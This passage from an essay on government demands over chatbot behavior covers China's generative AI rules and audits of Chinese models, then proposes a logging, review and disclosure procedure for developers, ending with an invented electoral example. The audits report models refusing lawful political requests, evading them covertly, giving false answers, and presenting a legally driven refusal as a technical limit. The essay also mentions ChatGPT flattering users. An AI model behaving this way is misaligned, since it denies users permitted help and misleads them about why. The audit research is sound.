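China began regulating these models earlier. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

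An official security standard turned these duties into a test. The February 2024 version required providers to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and could refuse no more than 5% of the second, so a provider could not pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

Separate Chinese rules for human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. A December 2025 draft combined protections similar to California's, such as a reminder after two hours of continuous use, with a ban on content that endangers national security. Because one regulation can contain both user protections and political restrictions, each provision needs its own assessment.

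### What audits of Chinese models found

Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned events or people that the government is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

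Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including four from China and four from the United States. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, for a total of 216 prompts.

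| Setting of the request | Refused by Chinese-developed models | Refused by US-developed models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese one. It referred the user to official channels instead.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organize people but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when supporters of the government asked for help with mobilization, the models refused 54% of the time. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in China's censorship of social media, where officials often tolerate criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. The models allowed less criticism than those officials do, refusing 42% of requests that criticized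 a government without organizing anyone.

An audit that counts only refusals will miss part of the restriction. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images.

### Training data or deliberate restriction

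A Chinese model might avoid a subject because of a company's instructions, or because decades of censorship have removed the subject from the Chinese text it was trained on. The state is partly responsible in both cases, but only in the first did a company change the model's rules to comply with the law.

Pan and Xu looked for signs of each explanation. If missing Chinese text were the main cause, models should refuse much less in English than in Chinese. They did refuse less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes a general technical weakness an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study based on a version from before the Measures, refused least. This fits the legal explanation, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and one model is not enough evidence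 to establish the law's effect.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a much larger effect of language. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 English questions about the Communist Party accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. The model evidently had the information, so a lack of it cannot explain the refusal, though a habit learned from Chinese text might.

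Refusals may also reflect ordinary caution. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a request and asking again. If the politics caused the refusals, the model should then refuse less often. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) instead gave 19 models 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Ten of the models helped almost as often with these as with other political claims. The benchmark attributes the low compliance of the two Chinese developers' models partly to censorship.

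Caution might also explain why American models refused some requests about China. Organizing a petition in Beijing can be dangerous, and a refusal may be meant to protect the user. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pan and Xu claim that regulation caused the patterns they found.

The clearest evidence of deliberate restriction is the regulator's public report, quoted by Pan and Xu, on an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025. In it, the regulator credits companies such as 360 with improving their models' accuracy in blocking politically sensitive content. The regulator may have exaggerated its success, but the report shows what it wanted and that it believed companies had complied. The audits show how the models behave and the report helps explain why, but neither shows how much of a particular refusal comes from a filter, from training or from the original data.

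### The five tests applied to China's rules

Like SB 1119, the Measures are published requirements, and a Chinese company that refuses to comply with them cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public. That gives the company a fair excuse for complying, but it does not make the rule legitimate.

China's government has formal authority to regulate companies in China. The main dispute is whether it may use that authority to control what citizens can learn about the government. Missouri's attorney general had a similar conflict of interest when he objected to a chatbot's ranking of Trump, but a court could have stopped him.

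The political restrictions fail the reasons test more clearly. A developer could defend rules against fraud or pornography without mentioning the Measures, but it would have to cite the law to defend refusing to say what happened at Tiananmen Square, or helping with a petition in Canada but not in China. Some of the false answers may be ordinary errors, but a developer could not defend a deliberate one on grounds of accuracy.

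Publishing a law is not enough for openness, because users may still not know when it has shaped an answer. ChatGLM sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that, as an AI assistant, it could "only provide objective information". A user would take this for a technical limit, when the real reason may be legal. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one model's answer left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and stated that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

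### What legality adds

A law has advantages over a private threat from an official. It is public, companies can challenge it in court, and legislators can repeal it. It also applies to competing companies alike, so an official cannot easily single out one he dislikes.

But these advantages depend on people being able to use them. A Californian who thinks SB 1119 treats teenagers like small children can testify against it, publish an article attacking it, vote against its sponsors or support a lawsuit. He may lose, but he had a fair chance to change the result, which gives him some reason to accept it. A Chinese citizen who objects to the Measures has no comparable chance, because the government that issued them also censors his objection and can punish him for organizing others who agree. A petition is one of the few lawful ways he might complain, and the models were especially unlikely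 to support that kind of activity.

Teenagers cannot vote on SB 1119 either. They have less say than adults, which is a reason to listen to them and to keep the restrictions narrow. But their parents can contest the law, teenagers can criticize it publicly, and it stops applying to them at 18, while the Measures continue to apply to Chinese citizens as adults.

Defenders of China's rules can reply that countries can legitimately have different speech laws. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which the First Amendment would mostly protect, and few people consider German law illegitimate. An American who expects every country to follow the US Constitution is making the kind of demand he would resent from Beijing. China's leaders might add that they value stability more than Americans do, and that many Chinese citizens agree.

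This is a good reply to anyone who condemns the Measures merely for restricting more speech than American law allows. It works less well for rules that protect the government from criticism. A German can argue in a newspaper that the ban on Holocaust denial is a mistake, and can challenge it in the constitutional court. Public support in China is also hard to judge, because people may say they approve of a rule when it is risky to disagree. If citizens could debate the Measures freely and still chose to keep them, foreigners would have much less reason to object.

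### Rules that reach users abroad

A state has a weak claim to make rules for people in other countries, even when it has a good claim to make them for its own people. When several governments acted against Grok's sexualized images in January 2026, some blocked the service only within their own borders, but a restriction built into a model is harder to limit to one country.

Liu and colleagues explain that a restriction's reach depends on where the developer puts it. A filter on the company's own servers affects only people who use that service. A restriction learned in training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so every copy of the model has it. According to research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists across languages and passes to other models that developers train on its answers.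 A student in Kenya could get an evasive answer about Taiwan from a local company's chatbot built on such a model, although neither the student nor the company is subject to Chinese law.

California's rules also affect users elsewhere, since OpenAI applies its principles for teenage users well beyond the state. This is less troubling, because the reason for stopping a chatbot from seducing a 14-year-old applies equally in Kenya and California. Time limits and age thresholds depend more on local judgment, and a company could leave those to each country.

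Developers in China could reduce the problem by putting legally required restrictions in a filter for Chinese users and leaving them out of the weights they release abroad. The law might not allow this, and it would cost more than training one model for everyone. US agencies can already ask their vendors about changes made for foreign regulators, but ordinary users abroad have no such right. A company that wants to build on a Chinese model can run a version of Liu's test by asking the model, in each language its customers speak, for help with a petition in Beijing and then with one in an invented city. It should count evasive answers as well as refusals.

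## How a developer can handle an outside demand for change

A company that builds on a Chinese model has to test the model to find its political restrictions, because nobody has told the company which ones a regulator wanted. A developer can spare its own users that work by handling each outside demand in a way it could later show them. Internet companies have dealt with government requests to remove posts for more than a decade, and their experience, including their mistakes, is useful at most of the steps.

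### Record who asked, for what and under which power

A demand can reach almost anyone at the company. A minister might write to the chief executive, a customer might raise it on a sales call, or the owner might message an engineer. Whoever receives it should enter it in a central log the same day and change nothing yet. Developers already handle requests for user data in a similar way. OpenAI (2025) makes police and government agencies submit requests through one portal and, except in emergencies, requires US agencies to produce a subpoena, warrant or similar document.

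The log should record the requester's name and office, exact words and deadline, the law or contract term he relies on, and anything he said about the consequences of refusing. After a phone call, the employee can email his notes to the caller and ask him to confirm them, which makes a veiled threat harder to deny later. But employees may leave things out of the log, and company lawyers may discourage detailed notes that a court could order the company to produce.

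The company should also check that the demand is real. Google has received fake court orders supposedly from five countries, including some that private individuals wrote in the name of German courts. Calling the published phone number of the office named in the demand will expose most forgeries.

### Separate the legal duty from the wish

One letter may contain both legal requirements and requests with no legal force, so a lawyer should go through it request by request and write down which provision applies, if any, and the penalty for not complying. When a government asks Microsoft to remove content, the company considers the requester's authority as well as the reasons for the request. Google generally relies on courts to decide whether a statement is defamatory, and might not act on an agency's informal letter.

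This step keeps a developer from doing more than the law requires. It works badly when the law is vague, as with China's duty to uphold "core socialist values", because a cautious lawyer may treat every official wish as a duty. The developer can ask the official in writing which provision applies. If neither the official nor the developer's lawyer can identify one, the developer should treat the request as a suggestion, which may still be a good one.

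### Judge the proposal without the requester's name

*UK drill music* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes how London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta in January 2022 about a song by the drill rapper Chinx (OS). Meta's specialists relied on what the police had told them about gang violence, found a veiled threat in the lyrics and removed a clip from Instagram. When the user appealed, Meta mistakenly sent the appeal to an ordinary reviewer without that background, who found no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again. The Board overturned the removal because Meta had too little evidence of a credible threat.

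The reviewer who did not know about the police request reached the same result as the Board. Meta fairly objects that reviewers without the context will sometimes restore a post that contains a real threat. A developer should therefore show reviewers the requester's evidence but not his name. The Board recommended that Meta ask officials which policy a post violates, why, and on what evidence. In *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence*, Meta agreed to standardize its forms as far as feasible, but said it does not typically require evidence from people who report content, including officials.

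Reviewers could vote on a proposed behavior rule before learning who requested it, using only the proposed wording, the evidence and some sample answers. They would then learn who made the request and vote again, explaining any change of mind. The requester's expertise is a good reason to change a vote, since a medicines regulator probably knows more about doses than the developer's policy staff, but fear of the requester is not. This method fails when the subject of a rule reveals who requested it, which would happen with a rule about one president's record on antisemitism.

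### Refuse, limit the change or amend the general rule

| Choice | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It keeps a rule the developer still believes in | It may cost a contract or bring penalties, and a developer may refuse out of pride when the complaint is right |
| A version for one customer or country | It affects only people over whom the requester has some claim | It can hide unequal treatment |
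| A general amendment | Everyone gets the same rule, which outsiders can find more easily | It lets one requester decide for people over whom he has no claim |

A developer can usually limit a change to some users with a filter or a few lines in the system prompt. Google (2026), for example, uses safety filters and "conditional system instructions" that operate outside the model. Limiting the change is often the best response to a demand with a narrow legal basis, but the people it affects may not know that others get different answers. If two banks use the same model and one has its version leave out how to complain to the financial ombudsman, that bank's customers get a worse answer and have nothing to compare it with.

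OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets useful limits on national versions of ChatGPT. The company published it while piloting a version for Estonian students. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not its substance or the balance of facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected answer should tell users what type of information is missing and why, so they can look for it elsewhere.

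These promises cover OpenAI's own consumer products, so they wouldn't help the bank's customers. The October 2025 edition of the spec also forbids localization from overriding the more important rules, but makes an exception for legal compliance. A law could therefore force a one-sided answer, although OpenAI has promised to label omissions and additions. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing a list of its limited versions and regularly asking all of them the same questions.

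### Require a second approver and a delay

Officials and customers will sometimes demand an immediate edit. Two people should still approve the new wording, and the second should neither report to the first nor manage the relationship with the requester. The developer should also hold the wording, perhaps for 24 hours, while someone tests it. It should publish the approvers' job titles so that outsiders can see that the review took place. Outsiders could not see this for xAI's edits.

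Delaying an edit can prolong the problem it is meant to fix. If OpenAI had waited a day before editing ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025, the model would have flattered users for another day. A developer could let one person restore an earlier approved version immediately, or add an emergency line that expires after 72 hours unless a second person approves it. Staff may start calling every edit an emergency, so the company should publish how often they use the exception. A second approver also offers little protection if the owner can dismiss both approvers and has told them what he wants.

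### Publish the demand with the change

Internet companies' reports on government removal requests are the closest precedent. In *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, Maynard draws on ten years of helping write Google's report to explain how it works. A request is what a government submits, and an item is one of the pages, videos or accounts the request names. For each item, Google records whether it removed the content under the law or under its own policies, or why it did not remove it. Google also counts government requests that ask it to check content against its own policies.

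Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* covers only demands from governments and courts. Google reports some private requests separately. A developer that used the same scope for its own report would omit demands from customers, advertisers and its owner.

Meta's main report, *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*, misses more. It counts posts Meta restricts in a country because of that country's law, but not posts it removes under its own policies, even if the police flagged them. It therefore left out the drill case. The Oversight Board had to file a Freedom of Information Act request to learn how common such requests from the police were. By the police's corrected figures, they made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies in a year, all about drill music, and 879 led to removals. Meta's platforms received 28 of the requests and removed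 content in response to 24. The police had first reported 286 requests, so it helps if both the company and the police keep records.

The Board asked Meta to report such requests by country and agency. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta called the work complete, citing its reports for the European Union and Türkiye and its published case studies. Neither report covers London, so the police force whose request started the dispute would appear only if Meta chose to include it in a case study.

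Counting requests is even less informative for behavior rules than for post removals. The police request about one song led Meta to remove 164 further posts, but a request to change one sentence in a system prompt could affect millions of answers. A developer therefore has to publish the wording of requests as well as their number.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists demands about behavior rules on its main transparency page. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports only government requests for users' data: 620 for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and reports no orders from member states that year. It defines orders as legally binding, so a ministry's non-binding letter about how ChatGPT describes a war would not count.

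Anthropic also publishes reports on data requests and on moderation in the EU. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes training on Claude's constitution separately from the moderation it counts, and notes that the EU's template does not always suit a service like Claude. OpenAI's October 2025 spec comes closest to promising fuller reporting. It commits the company to further transparency when it significantly adapts ChatGPT's behavior through system messages or because of local laws.

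When a developer publishes its system prompt, outsiders can see edits to the prompt but not changes made in training. Each published record of a change should therefore say which layer changed, such as the prompt or the training, and include test results from before and after.

Sometimes a developer is not allowed to publish the demand. Google has a category for suppression orders, which can forbid a company to reveal even that the order exists. Meta usually tells users which authority had their post restricted, but not in seven places, including India and Brazil, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. *The Santa Clara Principles*, a civil-society standard, says governments should permit disclosure unless a ban has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate, and should report their own demands. A developer under a suppression order can still publish the change if the order allows,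 and add the explanation when the ban ends. It can also use a public archive of requests run by a third party, which Ranking Digital Rights' *F6. Data about government requests for content or account restriction* accepts as an alternative to publishing the originals.

Disclosure may also provoke the requester. A federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. Openness can also help, since GSA softened its AI clause after public comment, but a company with one large government customer may not want to risk retaliation. Publishing every demand on a fixed schedule would be safer, because no official could treat publication as an attack on him in particular. This won't deter an official who wants the attention, for example to use in a campaign.

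### Set a date for review

A change made under pressure should expire on a set date unless reviewers adopt it again. Otherwise it may survive because nobody reviews it. The best date is soon after the requester loses their leverage, for instance after a license renewal. If the requester keeps that leverage, they may repeat the threat as the date approaches.

Refusals need review too, because the developer may have been wrong. Meta promised to re-examine a random sample of government requests to see whether it had handled them accurately and consistently. A developer could do the same, using staff who took no part in the original decisions.

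### An invented demand from receipt to publication

Suppose the Electoral Commission of Maravia, an invented country, emails a developer on March 1, 2027, three weeks before an election. By March 4, it wants the developer's chatbot to give the registration deadline and polling hours exactly as the commission publishes them, and to stop mentioning claims that the commission delayed the results in 2022. The employee who receives the email logs it and calls the commission's published number to confirm that the request is real. The next day an official phones to ask about progress and mentions that the company's operating license is up for renewal in June. She adds the call to the log and emails the official her notes.

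The company's lawyer finds that the electoral act prohibits false information about how to vote, but not criticism of the commission. The letter cites no other law. Testers then ask the chatbot 40 questions about voting in Maravia, and it gets 11 wrong, mostly by giving the old registration deadline.

The reviewers see both proposals without any mention of the country or the commission. They accept the first because the answers were wrong. They reject the second because a court has found that the results were two days late. No reviewer changes their vote after learning who asked for the changes or hearing the remark about the license.

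An engineer drafts a line telling the chatbot to refer all questions about the commission to its website. The second approver notices that this would also stop the chatbot from discussing the delay, a restriction the company has just refused to impose. The engineer narrows the line to cover only questions about voting dates, hours and places. After a 24-hour wait and another test, the company adds it to the system prompt for users in Maravia and publishes this entry the same day.

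| Field | Published entry, March 4, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Requester | Electoral Commission of Maravia, by email on March 1 and by phone on March 2 |
| First request | Give the registration deadline and polling hours as the commission publishes them |
| Legal basis | Electoral Act, section 14, on false information about how to vote |
| Decision | Accepted, because 11 of 40 test answers were wrong |
| Second request | Stop mentioning claims that the commission delayed the 2022 results |
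| Legal basis | The commission cited none, and the company found none |
| Decision | Refused, because a court found that the results were two days late |
| Consequences mentioned | The caller said that the company's license is up for renewal in June. The commission says this was not a warning. |
| New wording | "For voting dates, hours and places in Maravia, check the commission's current page and link to it." |
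| Layer and reach | System prompt, for users in Maravia only. No change to training or to the behavior specification. |
| Test after the change | 1 of 40 answers wrong |
| Approved by | Head of model policy and head of user safety, after a 24-hour wait |
| Withheld | The caller's name |
| Review | The new line expires on March 22. The company will review its refusal on July 1, after the license decision. |

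With this entry, an outsider can apply most of the five tests without relying on leaks. He still has to trust the company's account of the phone call and its claim that training did not change. He can partly check the claim about training by asking the model the same 40 questions through the API without the new line.

The chatbot could also be giving outdated deadlines in other countries. The company should test that separately and, if necessary, propose a general rule through its ordinary procedure. If a Maravian court had forbidden the company to mention the commission's email, it might still have been able to publish the new line, where it applied and when it would expire.
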